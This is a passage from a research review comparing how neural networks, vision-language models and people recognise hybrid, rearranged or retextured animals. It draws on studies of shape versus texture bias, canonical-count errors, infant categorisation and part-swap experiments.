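Geirhos and colleagues tested this by restyling the training pictures so that an object's texture no longer revealed its label. According to *Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (2019), they concluded that the procedure made networks more robust, more accurate and more inclined towards shape. Networks may already have had some ability to process shape without this training. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found that convolutional networks encode shape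 information and learn most of it in the first few passes through the training pictures. This finding fits Baker and Kellman's latency problem.

ImageNet also differs from ordinary visual experience because it consists of unconnected photographs, whereas a person or an animal sees the same object from one moment to the next as it turns or as the viewer moves. *Computational origins of shape perception* describes general-purpose learning systems that developed shape perception from the visual experience of human adults and newborn chicks, without built-in knowledge of shape. Removing different kinds of experience from the training data showed that the systems needed varied views linked in time to develop it.

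Others who hold the training view think the tests are misleading. Alvarez (2024), with Fenil Doshi and Talia Konkle, argued that shape bias measures how a network weighs shape against texture, not how well it represents either.

The same three researchers, with Thomas Fel, built a test that avoids the problem and described it in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. An image generator makes 16 square tiles that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The network gets credit only if it names both. Because both pictures use the same tiles, a network that only listed local features would have little basis for telling them apart. Some networks failed almost completely, but the best came close to human performance. Two transformers of the same size, one trained on labels and the other on matching pictures with text,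 got very different scores despite similar accuracy on ImageNet.

This is a serious problem for any claim that networks in general can't represent configuration. But it doesn't show which part of the training made the difference, because training on pictures paired with text differs from training on ImageNet in both content and task. Retraining doesn't always help, either. Restyled training pictures raised networks' shape bias but hardly changed their scores on the anagrams, as Kayyam would expect. The anagram researchers also point out that their test concerns whole objects and doesn't directly measure how networks combine parts. A network might tell a wolf from an elephant by the overall arrangement and still be unable to report that a hybrid has a cat's head.

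In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Tom Burgert and three co-authors systematically suppressed shape, texture and colour, rather than making shape and texture compete, and measured how much each network's performance fell. They found that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, and that newer training methods and designs substantially reduce this reliance. One of those designs, ConvNeXt, is convolutional, which counts against Kayyam's claim that convolution is to blame. The pattern also differed between everyday photographs, medical images and images of the Earth from above, which suggests that networks adapt to whatever is informative in their training data. Kayyam replies that suppression never removes a cue completely, so a network may be using what is left of it.

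The weakness of the training view is that its holders can explain almost any result by crediting successes to good training and blaming failures on bad training. To make a testable prediction, they have to say in advance which change will help, and on which pictures. They also have to answer Yuille and Liu, who would expect a network trained on some hybrids to improve only on those hybrids. A fair test would therefore hold some combinations back. For example, a researcher could train a network on cats' heads with the bodies of dogs and horses, and on cows' bodies with other heads, and then test it on a cat's head with a cow's body.

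### Prior knowledge over visible evidence

The image encoder of a vision-language model may pass on evidence that an animal has five legs, but the language model may still write "four". *Vision Language Models are Biased* (An Vo and colleagues) attributes this error to expectations the language model learned from its training text.

Alzahrani and colleagues describe the process using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In their account, the model quickly recognises a rabbit, recalls that rabbits have two ears, and answers without counting. Their first piece of evidence is that most of the wrong answers gave the canonical count. If the models were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers should be spread over several numbers.

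Pictures with missing parts make the case stronger. A model may answer "four" for a five-legged dog because it overlooked a leg, but overlooking a leg can't explain the same answer for a three-legged dog. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual count even more often when editing removed parts than when it added them.

They then looked for what triggers the recall. Writing "animal" instead of "parrot" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have been recognising the parrot in the picture. Blurring everything except the counted parts made recognition harder and counting slightly better. Vo and colleagues found a larger improvement when they removed the background, but this also removes clutter, which might make counting easier regardless of expectation. The share of expected answers fell by about twice as much as accuracy rose, so many answers changed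 from the expected error to a different one, and reducing recall was not enough by itself to enable the models to count.

The effect of warnings supports the same conclusion. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw. This helped only a little, though it should have helped a great deal if the right count had been fully available and the models had merely failed to use it. Letting models reason at length before answering also brought small gains. The researchers conclude that the evidence is "partially available but underused", which leaves open the possibility that the encoder lost some of it too.

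Prior knowledge doesn't always override the picture, either. When Golovanevsky and colleagues showed models a blue strawberry and asked for the colour of this strawberry, the models usually answered correctly. When asked for the colour of most strawberries, they often answered "blue", making the opposite mistake of letting the picture override prior knowledge. The answer from prior knowledge often led in the earlier layers before the visible colour overtook it. These results may differ from those on counting because colour covers the whole strawberry, while a fifth leg takes up a small part of the picture and the model has to tell it apart from four others. Proponents of the prior-knowledge explanation still need to specify when expectation overrides the picture, and they have only begun to do so.

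### Where the views are compatible

The views partly concern different steps. An encoder that collects local features could still supply evidence of a fifth leg, because a leg looks like a leg wherever it is attached. The local-features view and the prior-knowledge view can therefore both be right about the five-legged dog. They conflict over a dog whose head grows from the wrong end. A model can register the misplaced head and ignore it only if the encoder represents the arrangement of the parts, and according to the local-features view it does not.

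The local-features view and the training view also overlap. Baker and Kellman described networks trained on photographs, and Burgert and colleagues later agreed that convolutional networks of this kind depend on local shape. Neither result implies that different training would leave the networks unchanged. Yuille and Liu limited their doubts to deep networks "in their current forms", so a later network that passes a test of configuration doesn't refute them. It does make their dictionary of templates a poorer description of networks in general. The sharpest disagreement is with Kayyam and concerns only feed-forward convolutional networks.

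Prior knowledge also comes from training, so the training explanation could cover these failures too. But the two explanations call for different remedies. If the encoder never learned to represent an extra leg, the model needs different training. If the encoder does represent the leg but the answer doesn't depend on it, it may be enough to make the language model give more weight to that part of the picture. Vo and colleagues report that models explicitly trained to count did better than the leading general models, but such training could work either by improving the encoder or by making the language model rely more on what the encoder represents.

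Not every researcher has made a prediction for every kind of composite, so some of the entries below apply an argument to cases its proponents didn't discuss. The kind of error a model makes often distinguishes the views better than the number of errors. For example, miscounting the legs of a five-legged dog is consistent with all three views, but only the prior-knowledge view implies that most of the wrong answers will be "four".

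| Composite | Local-features view | Training view | Prior-knowledge view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed species | The label follows the species with the strongest local features, and the model can't say reliably which part came from which animal | The result depends on which cues training rewarded, and improves when training requires the model to tell parts apart | The model names one familiar animal and describes the other parts as if they belonged to it |
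| Misplaced parts | The label hardly changes, because the local features are still there | Some models notice and others don't, depending on their training | The model describes a normal arrangement although it has registered the odd one |
| Odd setting | The label shifts towards things that usually appear in that setting | Errors become rarer as the training pictures show objects in more varied settings | The model reports what it expects to find there, and directing it to the object helps |
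| Altered count | Counts are unreliable, and not only for objects with a well-known number of parts | Errors become rarer with practice in counting or with altered examples | Most wrong answers give the canonical count, even when the change is easy to see |

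## How people recognise hybrid and rearranged animals

People shown a picture of a cat's head on a dog's body can name the whole animal, and they can also list its parts and work out which animal each came from. "Part-based recognition" can mean either ability. If the only choices are "cat" and "dog", adults tend to name the animal by its head. A network that labels the picture "cat" matches those adults' usual answer, but the label doesn't show whether the network could have listed the parts.

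### Simple volumes and their arrangement

The best-known theory of how people recognise objects by their parts is the psychologist Irving Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987). In this theory, people divide an object into simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, and identify it by which volumes it has and how they fit together. Biederman called the volumes geons and argued that people need at most 36 kinds.

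The visual system first extracts edges, which gives something like a line drawing. It then divides the object wherever the outline turns sharply inwards, because this usually happens where two rounded volumes meet, such as a neck and a trunk. It identifies the geon in each piece from properties of the edges that stay much the same from most viewpoints, such as whether they are straight or curved and whether they are parallel. Finally, it compares the whole arrangement with descriptions of objects in memory. The match can be partial, and its strength is proportional to the similarity of the components.

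The description has to include relations as well as geons: the geons' relative sizes, their orientations and where they join. An arc on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc on top makes a pail. Biederman compares this to speech, in which "fur" and "rough" contain the same sounds in a different order, and about 44 sounds are enough for every word in English. Similarly, 36 geons can fill three slots in 36³, or 46,656, ways, even before counting the ways to join them. Yuille and Liu recommend this principle, called compositionality, for machines.

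Only the last step depends on knowing the object, so someone looking at a completely unfamiliar thing should still be able to identify its volumes and how they connect. Biederman illustrates this with a drawing of a nonsense object built from a block, a funnel, an arc and various pipes. People almost all describe its parts the same way. They may eventually say it resembles a badly made hot dog cart, much as a ten-letter word with four wrong letters still resembles the correct word. They also quickly realise that it belongs to no familiar category, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't report.

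Biederman's theory explains quite well how someone could describe a horse with wings. It explains less well how people tell cats from dogs, because both have nearly the same geons: a rounded trunk on four cylinders, with a head at one end and a tail at the other. Their heads differ mostly in degree, such as in the length of the snout. Biederman deliberately left precise measurements out of the first stage of recognition, because people make them slowly and often get them wrong, and he gave colour and texture only a secondary role. So the theory predicts that people will see a head on a trunk, but it doesn't fully explain how they know the head is a cat's.

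### Stored views and whole objects

View-based theories propose that people remember how an object looks from particular viewpoints, as a spatial layout of local features rather than a list of parts, and line up a new image with these memories, for example by mentally rotating it. Holistic theories also treat the object as one unit. Some psychologists think this applies only to rigid objects such as kettles, and that recognising animals, whose parts move, requires a description of the parts and the relations between them. Dual-route theory is a compromise in which people use both kinds of representation, and attention affects which one dominates. Jüttner, Wakui and colleagues review these proposals in *Developmental trajectories of part-based and configural object recognition in adolescence*.

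In a simple view-based theory, a cat-headed dog resembles both remembered cats and remembered dogs, and the better overall match should determine the name. That would often be the dog, since the body takes up more of the picture. Describing the mixture would require some further process. In Biederman's theory, a person first forms a description of the animal, and the name then depends on the best partial match. In the dual-route theory, a person might name the hybrid at a glance from its overall look but have to attend to it to list its parts. Without further assumptions, none of these theories predicts that a head should count for more than a body.

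Biederman used priming, in which seeing one picture makes a related picture easier to recognise later, to try to decide between the theories. If the benefit remains after the picture is changed, the memory behind it probably doesn't include whatever changed. In *Psychophysical Analyses of Perceptual Representations*, a final report to the US Air Force's research office, Biederman concluded that the memory records an arrangement of simple volumes, not the exact edges or an overall model of the object. Moving or resizing the picture made no difference to the benefit, which is evidence against a memory that works like a stored photograph. But the experiments tested how people recognise objects quickly, and someone puzzling over a hybrid has time to use other methods.

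### Infants and the heads of cats and dogs

Infants can't say what they see, so researchers measure how long they look. *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* explains the usual method, which relies on infants' tendency to look longer at new things than at familiar ones. Experimenters show infants a series of cats, then a new cat and a dog side by side. If the infants look longer at the dog, they have formed a category that includes the new cat but not the dog.

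Quinn and Eimas (1996), in *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants*, ran eight experiments to find out which parts of the pictures three- and four-month-olds use to tell cats from dogs. They found that infants needed information from the head, and that this information was enough on its own. It came from the features inside the face and the outline of the head.

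Removing an animal's head to test the body has a drawback, because a headless animal is strange in itself. A hybrid has both parts, and they suggest different answers. Spencer, Quinn and colleagues (1997), in *Heads You Win, Tails You Lose*, made photographs of cats' heads on dogs' bodies and dogs' heads on cats' bodies. After seeing a series of cats, an infant who goes by the head should prefer the dog-headed cat as the newer animal, while one who goes by the body should prefer the cat-headed dog. In two experiments, four-month-olds relied on the head, though they saw the pictures only briefly and might have used the body more if they had had longer to look.

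The infants could have been responding to eyes, fur or colour rather than to the shape of the head. *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001) tested this with filled-in outlines, which show none of these. Infants still told cats from dogs, and could do so from the outline of the head but not the body. So fur isn't necessary for the head preference, although infants may well use it when they can see it.

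This does not show that infants have a general rule that heads matter most. In *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, French, Mareschal and colleagues discuss an asymmetry: infants who have seen cats treat a dog as new, but infants who have seen dogs do not treat a cat as new. They attribute this to the pictures, in which the cats' features mostly fall within the range of the dogs' features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cats' snouts are 2 to 4 centimetres long and the dogs' are 2 to 12. A 9-centimetre snout would then surprise an infant who had seen only the cats, but a 3-centimetre snout would not surprise one who had seen only the dogs.

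This suggests that the infants learned the categories from the pictures during the experiment, and they may have learned to prefer heads in the same way. If the cats and dogs in the pictures differ more in their heads than in their bodies, an infant who learns quickly from the pictures will end up relying on heads. With greyhounds and short-legged cats, the body might be more useful. To find out whether infants prefer heads in general or use whichever part is more informative, an experimenter would need pictures in which the bodies differ at least as much as the heads.

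### Adults and the head preference

Adults, who have seen many cats and dogs before the experiment begins, also rely mainly on the head and face. Spencer and colleagues showed them the same kinds of pictures in two further experiments. They found this pattern both when adults rated how typical an animal was of its category and when they had to choose which category it belonged to.

However, Spencer and colleagues concluded from the reaction times that the kind of information that dominates may change with age and with the task. A choice between "cat" and "dog" records only the final answer. Two people could both choose "cat" for a cat-headed dog, one without noticing the body and the other after hesitating over it, and only their reaction times might show the difference.

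People give the head more weight than other parts, so the hypothetical classifier whose label depended about twice as much on the head as on the body isn't odd by human standards. A tester who assumed that each part should count equally, or in proportion to its area, would mark adults' answers as biased. But when a network and a person choose the same label, that is weak evidence that they reached it in the same way, since the network may be responding only to the fur on the head.

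### When infants begin to use the body

Bodies begin to affect infants' categories later in the first year, at least when infants are distinguishing people from other animals. Axelsson (2009), in *Infants' Developing Use of Body Information in Forming Categorical Representations*, showed infants a series of either humans or animals. The test paired a new member of the same category with a hybrid that had a head from that category and a body from the other. Because both heads came from the familiar category, an infant who used only the head had no reason to prefer the hybrid.

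Five-month-olds showed no preference. Seven-month-olds who had seen animals looked longer at an animal's head on a human body, but those who had seen humans did not look longer at a human head on an animal's body, whereas nine-month-olds did. A separate test found no sign that infants simply liked looking at hybrids. Axelsson also found no clear relationship between the results and the infants' motor development, mental development or earlier exposure to animals.

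In *The role of bodies in infants' categorical representations of humans and non-human animals*, Axelsson, Moore and colleagues also recorded where seven-month-olds looked. Infants who saw humans directed a larger share of their glances at the bodies than those who saw animals but, unlike the animal group, showed no preference for the hybrid with the unfamiliar body. Infants can therefore look at a part without using it to form a category. The researchers suggest that infants of this age are still learning what human bodies look like, and that they form a summary of "animal" more readily.

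Infants may also be sensitive to whether a head and a body belong together. In one experiment in *Infant Sensitivity to Age-Based Social Categories in Full-Body Displays*, infants preferred pictures of an adult's head on an infant's body to pictures in which the head and body matched in age. The researchers interpret this as sensitivity to the mismatch. But other experiments in the same series found that infants like looking at adult faces and, when the bodies are the same size, at full-length pictures of other infants. The hybrid combined an adult face with an infant body, so infants might have preferred it without noticing the mismatch.

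### Changed parts and changed proportions

People can name an animal without knowing exactly how it is built. Jüttner and colleagues tested 312 schoolchildren aged 7 to 16 and 80 adults in three experiments. In the first, participants saw three pictures of the same animal and, with no time limit, picked the one that showed what it really looks like. For 14 animals, the two wrong pictures had a part from another species, such as the wrong tail on a fox or the wrong head on a cow. For another 14, the wrong pictures had altered proportions, such as a head that was too large or a body stretched sideways. The researchers altered pictures of vehicles, kettles and other manufactured objects in the same way.

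The researchers chose the pictures so that the two kinds of change would be equally hard for adults, but they were not equally hard for children. The table shows the share of correct answers for upright pictures, with animals and manufactured objects combined. The figures for children come from those who answered fastest on changed parts, but the researchers report that accuracy in the full groups was only slightly different.

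| Group | Changed part | Changed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 7–8 | 64% | 44% |
| Ages 9–10 | 67% | 50% |
| Adults | 77% | 75% |

Random guessing would score 33%. If people either know the answer or guess at random, a score of 44% means they knew it about 16% of the time, because 0.16 + 0.84/3 = 0.44. By the same calculation, adults knew the answer for about 65% of the changed parts. Even adults therefore miss a fair number of hybrids when the substitution is subtle, though the researchers aimed for a score of about 75% and could have raised it by choosing easier pictures.

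Every participant could name every animal and object, but the youngest children still often picked a cow with the wrong proportions. Children aged 11 or 12 did about as well as adults on upright pictures of both kinds, but turning the pictures upside down still affected their recognition of proportions more than it affected adults'. An earlier experiment by Davidoff and Roberson, which used a larger set of the same kind of animal pictures, also found that children matched adults on changed parts from about age 11, but not on changed proportions until 15 or 16.

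The children had difficulty even though they could see the changes. Davidoff and Roberson had also asked people whether two pictures were the same or different, and at every age people found it easier to detect altered proportions than a swapped part. Jüttner and colleagues cite this as evidence against view-based theories. Stretching a cow changes more of the image than replacing its tail, so if children compared each picture with a remembered view, the stretched cow should have been easier to reject.

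The next experiment tested whether children have trouble with all relations between parts or only with exact proportions. Participants learned six invented objects, each built from three geons, until they could identify them with at least 90% accuracy. The test used four objects built from the same three geons, so knowing the geons wasn't enough to tell them apart. Some wrong pictures replaced a geon, and others changed which of two geons was larger. With upright pictures, seven- and eight-year-olds did about as well as adults with both kinds of change.

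A final experiment used the same objects but only made a geon slightly longer or shorter, or increased or reduced the difference in size between two geons without changing which was larger. The seven- and eight-year-olds again did worse with relations than with parts, while adults did equally well with both. Memory for exact proportions therefore develops late, although children can already use a simple relation such as "larger than" by the age of seven.

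This matters for pictures of rearranged animals because a dog with its head at the wrong end breaks a simple relation between parts rather than a fine proportion. Jüttner and colleagues avoided making such changes to real animals because they thought the results would look grotesque and be too easy to spot. They changed the relative size of parts but not their position, so they didn't show directly that a seven-year-old would notice the misplaced head, though it would be surprising if one didn't. A network that can't tell which end of the dog the head is on has a more basic problem than one that misses a slightly enlarged head, as many children do.

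Some younger children rely on parts even when they can see how the parts are arranged. Jüttner and colleagues describe a study by Mash (2006) in which children and adults judged how similar unfamiliar objects were. The youngest, aged five, mostly went by the shape of a single part, and older participants increasingly considered the arrangement as well. Jüttner and colleagues also cite several studies, including Rakison and Butterworth's (1998) work with toddlers and toy animals and vehicles, which found that very young children attend selectively to parts when they sort objects. Sorting by legs or wheels is an efficient way to separate animals from vehicles, and it shows that people, too, can use a part as a shortcut without considering how it fits the rest of the object.

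### Describing a mixture in words

People who can answer freely can name both animals in a hybrid, which a forced choice between them would not allow. According to *Word-formation patterns in a cross-linguistic perspective* (2011), earlier research found that speakers of Germanic languages, such as English and German, mostly name an object merged from two identifiable parts by joining two nouns.

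A longer description may make one part of the hybrid the main noun. Mashal, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *Language effects on the conceptualization of hybrids*, studied a proposed ranking in which humans come first, followed by animals, plants and objects. In one experiment, 21 people read a phrase such as "a man with a horse's head", saw a hybrid and judged whether the phrase described it. The ranking affected their judgements. It had no detectable effect on 29 others who read balanced phrases such as "half-human half-horse", or on 30 who saw a hybrid and had to assign it to one of its two categories.

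The researchers conclude that the ranking affects how people describe a hybrid in an unbalanced phrase, not how they categorise it. People tend to make the higher-ranking member the main noun. The groups were small, so the other two experiments could have missed a weak effect. Still, the results suggest that the wording of a description may not directly reflect what someone thinks the animal is.

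The same caution applies to scoring a vision-language model. "A dog with a cat's head" and "a cat with a dog's body" describe the same picture, so a grader should accept both. If the grader recorded only the main noun, the first description would count as "dog", although adults who have to choose between the two animals usually pick the one that supplied the head, here the cat. A tester comparing a model with people on naming should give both the same list of choices. For listing parts, the tester should ask both which animal supplied the head and which supplied the body, and score the two answers separately.

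## What networks answer when an animal mixes two species

Adults who have to call a cat-headed dog either a cat or a dog usually go by its head. A classifier also has to choose, but the best-known experiments on what it goes by put the surface of an animal on the shape of something else, rather than one animal's head on another's body.

### A sofa with a leopard's spots

Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, gave the convolutional network CaffeNet a picture of a leopard-print sofa. The network returned label 290, which is "jaguar" in ImageNet's list. Commercial recognition services did no better on the picture rotated 90 degrees. The rotation may have mattered, since Khurshudov admits to having "cheated a bit" by using it.

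Khurshudov suspected that networks recognize big cats by their spots. Jaguars have large rosettes with a small spot inside, leopards have smaller rosettes, and cheetahs have plain spots, so a network can tell the three cats apart by their coats and ignore the jaw, paws and tail. A coat also looks much the same whether the animal is lying on a branch or walking away, while its outline changes. Spotted sofas are rare in the training photographs, so a network that identifies big cats by their spots makes very few errors in training. Khurshudov didn't expect larger collections of photographs to solve the problem, because some object will always have an unexpected pattern.

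This is only one picture, and confirming that the spots caused the answer would require testing the same sofa in plain cloth. But the answer is clearly wrong, and the network could have given a correct one because ImageNet has a label for a couch.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues tested the same suspicion with 1,280 pictures, including the elephant-skinned cat. They took 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures from 16 categories, such as cat, bear, bottle and truck, and used style transfer to apply the textures to the objects. They tested four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and used only source photographs that all four labelled correctly. To compare the networks with people, they converted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

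The project involved 97 people in nine experiments, but only ten of them did the main experiment. Each of the ten judged all 1,280 pictures. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. They asked which category the person saw and explained that there was no right answer. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of visual noise intended to limit further processing in the brain. The person then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons.

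The score is the shape bias. If N_shape answers match the shape and N_texture answers match the texture, then

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Suppose that 200 answers match the shape, 700 match the texture and 380 match neither. The shape bias is 200/900, or 22%.

| Who or what answered | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
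| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Only ten people took part, and the icons may have encouraged them to match outlines, but neither is likely to explain a gap this wide. The networks also differed a good deal from one another. AlexNet, the oldest, came close to an even split.

The scores for the elephant-skinned cat show how little an animal's outline can contribute to recognition. ResNet-50 gave 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving about 0.1% for all other labels combined, including the cats. A patch of elephant skin with no cat in it produced the same top three labels in the same order, with elephant at 81.4%. The cat's outline lowered the elephant score but barely raised the scores for cats.

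Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, each redone in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434, so that surface texture no longer indicated the label. They used a different style-transfer program from the one that made the test pictures, which makes it less likely that the network simply learned to undo one program's effects. The network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

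A further comparison suggests that ordinary training hadn't produced this because small patches are enough to identify much of ImageNet. A version of the network that could use only patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When the researchers trained and tested both versions on restyled photographs, the restricted version scored 10.0% on the same measure and the full network scored 79.0%.

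After training on restyled pictures alone, ResNet-50's top prediction was correct for 60.2% of ordinary photographs, down from 76.1%. Training on both kinds and then finishing on ordinary photographs brought accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original. The network trained only on restyled pictures was also more accurate on almost every distortion the researchers tried, though not on blur. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture came from the training pictures, not the network's design. However, shape bias is a relative measure, so part of the rise may reflect weaker use of texture rather than stronger use of shape.

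### Shape bias in later models

Those four networks date from 2012 to 2015, and their scores are weak evidence about later networks. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) presents a training scheme modelled on how human vision develops and reports that the resulting networks rely on shape. It reports each network's shape bias as the median over categories, so its figures aren't directly comparable with averages.

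A vision-language model's answer may depend on how the question is worded. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that the wording of a prompt affects how much a model relies on shape rather than texture. Prompts that directed the model towards shape often gave much the same results as neutral prompts, while prompts about texture changed the answers more. This suggests that the models rely more on shape by default but can also use texture. In two of them, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1, automatically written prompts increased the use of texture more than the researchers' own prompts did. Steering generally had no significant effect on accuracy, so the prompts seem to have changed which evidence the models used rather than how well they recognised the images.

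The measured shape bias also depends on the list of labels used for scoring. With the full list, Kim and colleagues found that networks matched the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%, which implies a shape bias of 16%. With a shortened list, the same networks matched the shape in 20% of the same pictures and the texture in 30%, which implies a shape bias of 40%.

All this work is older than the leading models of late 2026, so it can't show whether they would classify an elephant-skinned cat as a cat or an elephant. It does show that a strong preference for texture is not a fixed feature of machine vision.

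### Splicing one bird into another

In a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, the skin covers the whole animal, so the picture can't show which parts of the animal a label depends on. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaces one region at a time instead. Suppose a network labels a photograph "crested auklet", and we want to know why it didn't label it "red-faced cormorant". The program takes a second photograph, which the network labels "red-faced cormorant", and looks for the smallest set of regions that changes the first photograph's label when copied into it from the second.

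The copying takes place part-way through the network and not in the photograph. The network, a VGG-16 trained on 200 species of bird, turns each picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with 512 numbers in each, before its last layers choose a label. If f(I) is the grid for the first bird and f(I′) the grid for the second, the mixed grid is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here a is a list of 49 zeros and ones that marks the cells to replace, P rearranges the second bird's cells so that any cell can go in any position, and ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in the list. The program tries all 2,401 (49 × 49) ways of replacing one cell with one of the second bird's, keeps the replacement that most increases the score of the second species, and repeats until the label changes.

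On average, the label flipped after 7.4 replacements when the second species was chosen at random and after 5.3 when the two species were similar, or roughly an eighth of the grid. In 97% of cases the chosen cells were on the birds rather than the background, usually close to a named point on the body such as the crown, neck or wing. The features that changed the label included head plumage, wing spots and wing colour. The network had mistaken one blackbird, whose red wing patch was largely hidden, for a cowbird. Copying in a red patch from another photograph moved the score towards the right species.

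Which part of the first bird mattered depended on the species it was compared with. The program picked the same place on the first bird 78% of the time when the researchers used a different photograph of the same second species, but 42% of the time when they changed the second species. The network therefore relied on whatever distinguished the two species, rather than on a fixed ranking of parts with the head at the top. This is reasonable for a system that has to separate 200 kinds of bird.

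The two cells showed the same body part only 20% of the time, and in one case the program replaced the first bird's head with the second bird's long legs. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, illustrate the problem with a wing replaced by a head. They added a second network that judges whether two cells show the same part, and made the search favour matching pairs. They also let the search use several photographs of the second species. Both methods used the same VGG-16 design, and the figures cover all the replacements needed to change the label.

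| Bird photographs | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements before the label flips | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Same part in both cells | 8.3% | 35.3% |
| Cells near a nameable part | 54.6% | 68.5% |

The researchers' breakdown indicates that the swaps became more effective because there were more photographs to copy from, not because the parts were matched. Favouring matching parts, with only one photograph to copy from, increased the number of replacements from 5.5 to 6.8. Having more photographs, without the matching, reduced it to 3.5. Some loss from matching is to be expected, because narrowing the choice of replacements can't improve the best one available. More surprisingly, the unrestricted search seldom paired a wing with a wing or a head with a head. This suggests that the label doesn't depend heavily on each part being in its proper place, since otherwise putting a head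 where the wing should be ought to be a poor way to change it.

A handful of distinctive regions is enough to change the predicted species, but this doesn't prove that the network ignores where those regions are. By this stage of the network, each cell has a receptive field that covers much of the photograph, so a cell over the wing also carries information about the rest of the bird.

### Swapping one part at a time

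A program that searches for swaps that flip the label reports the most effective ones, and an ordinary swap may have much less effect. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured ordinary swaps, using a network designed to keep information about each part separate. In a normal transformer, self-attention mixes information from the whole picture into every patch. The researchers also tested earlier classifiers built to explain their labels by parts. When they blanked out a part, blurred it or filled it with noise, between 62% and 108% of the score credited to that part remained, so most of the score was coming from somewhere else.

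Their own network divides an object into six parts, without anyone having marked the parts in the training pictures, and processes each part alone. It scores each part against every class. It also scores each of the 15 pairs of parts, using only the two parts concerned. The total for class c is a plain sum:

z_c = Σ (scores of the parts for c) + Σ (scores of the pairs for c)

In the swap test, the researchers replaced one part of an object with the same part from an object of another class. They first used six collections of closely related classes: birds, aircraft, cars, flowers, pets and dog breeds. The swapped part's own score pointed to the donor's class in 57 to 80% of cases, to the original class in at most 0.5%, and to a third class in the rest. Yet the label for the whole image changed in only 9 to 19% of cases.

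The two results are compatible. After one swap, the other five parts and ten of the 15 pairs are unchanged and still favour the original class. The label of the whole image can therefore stay the same even when the network has identified the foreign part correctly, and someone who saw only the label would wrongly conclude that the network had missed the swap. The label changed more often in three of the four collections of everyday objects, and in about half of the cases in one of them. Tomczyk and colleagues attribute this to classes that differ in several parts at once.

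The researchers also tested which parts could change the label by replacing parts of birds in 60 photographs with those of the network's second-choice species. A single swap changed the label to that species in 14% of cases overall, but in 60% when the part was the breast and belly. The network's design may contribute to this, since it weights a part's score by the share of the bird that the part covers, and a breast is larger than a head. People seem to do nearly the opposite with cats and dogs. When the researchers began with the part that contributed most, one swap was enough for 37 of the 60 birds. The network relabeled one Brewer's blackbird as a red-winged blackbird when its wing was replaced with that species' wing, which has a red shoulder patch.

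The most useful comparison for hybrid animals is with a version of the same network with ordinary attention. Tomczyk and colleagues made the same 1,040 swaps in both versions, again with parts from the second-choice species.

| After one part is swapped | Parts kept apart | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped part favours the donor | 64.7% | 11.3% |
| Swapped part favours the original species | 3.1% | 86.3% |
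| Label changes to the donor | 17.2% | 5.7% |

With ordinary attention, the network processed the foreign part together with the rest of the original bird, and the part's score supported the original species. If the same happened with a photograph of a cat-headed dog, the representation of the head could become more dog-like through the layers. A question about the head alone might then get the answer "dog", even though the network could recognise a cat's head in isolation.

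But the researchers made all these swaps inside the model, by exchanging the vectors that stand for the patches. They pasted photographs together only to illustrate the result. The network also kept the division into parts that it had computed from the original, unmixed photograph. With a real composite, it would first have to find the animal and divide it into parts, a step that uses the whole image and can affect the result considerably. When the researchers blanked out a part but kept the original division, the contributions the network assigned to the parts predicted the effect almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.93. When they let the network divide the edited picture afresh, the correlation fell to 0.62.

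### Animals halfway between two species

A different way to mix two species is to blend them throughout, so that no part clearly belongs to either. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, took their inspiration from the old drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. An image generator works from a list of numbers that encodes its text prompt, and the researchers mixed the lists for "a duck" and "a rabbit":

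e(α) = (1 − α) e_duck + α e_rabbit

The generator draws a duck when α is 0 and a rabbit when α is 1. Hu and colleagues made 300 pictures by combining five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7, six settings for how closely the generator follows its prompt, and ten random starting points. Twenty people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". The researchers excluded one person from the analysis because that person's answers followed an unrealistic pattern. Another 20 people did the same task with elephants and rabbits.

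The researchers ran eight classifiers trained on ImageNet on the same pictures. They averaged each classifier's scores for ImageNet's three kinds of rabbit (r) and two kinds of duck (d), and used r / (r + d) as its probability of answering "rabbit". From these probabilities they simulated as many participants as there were in the human group, then looked for the mixture at which each group would answer "rabbit" half the time.

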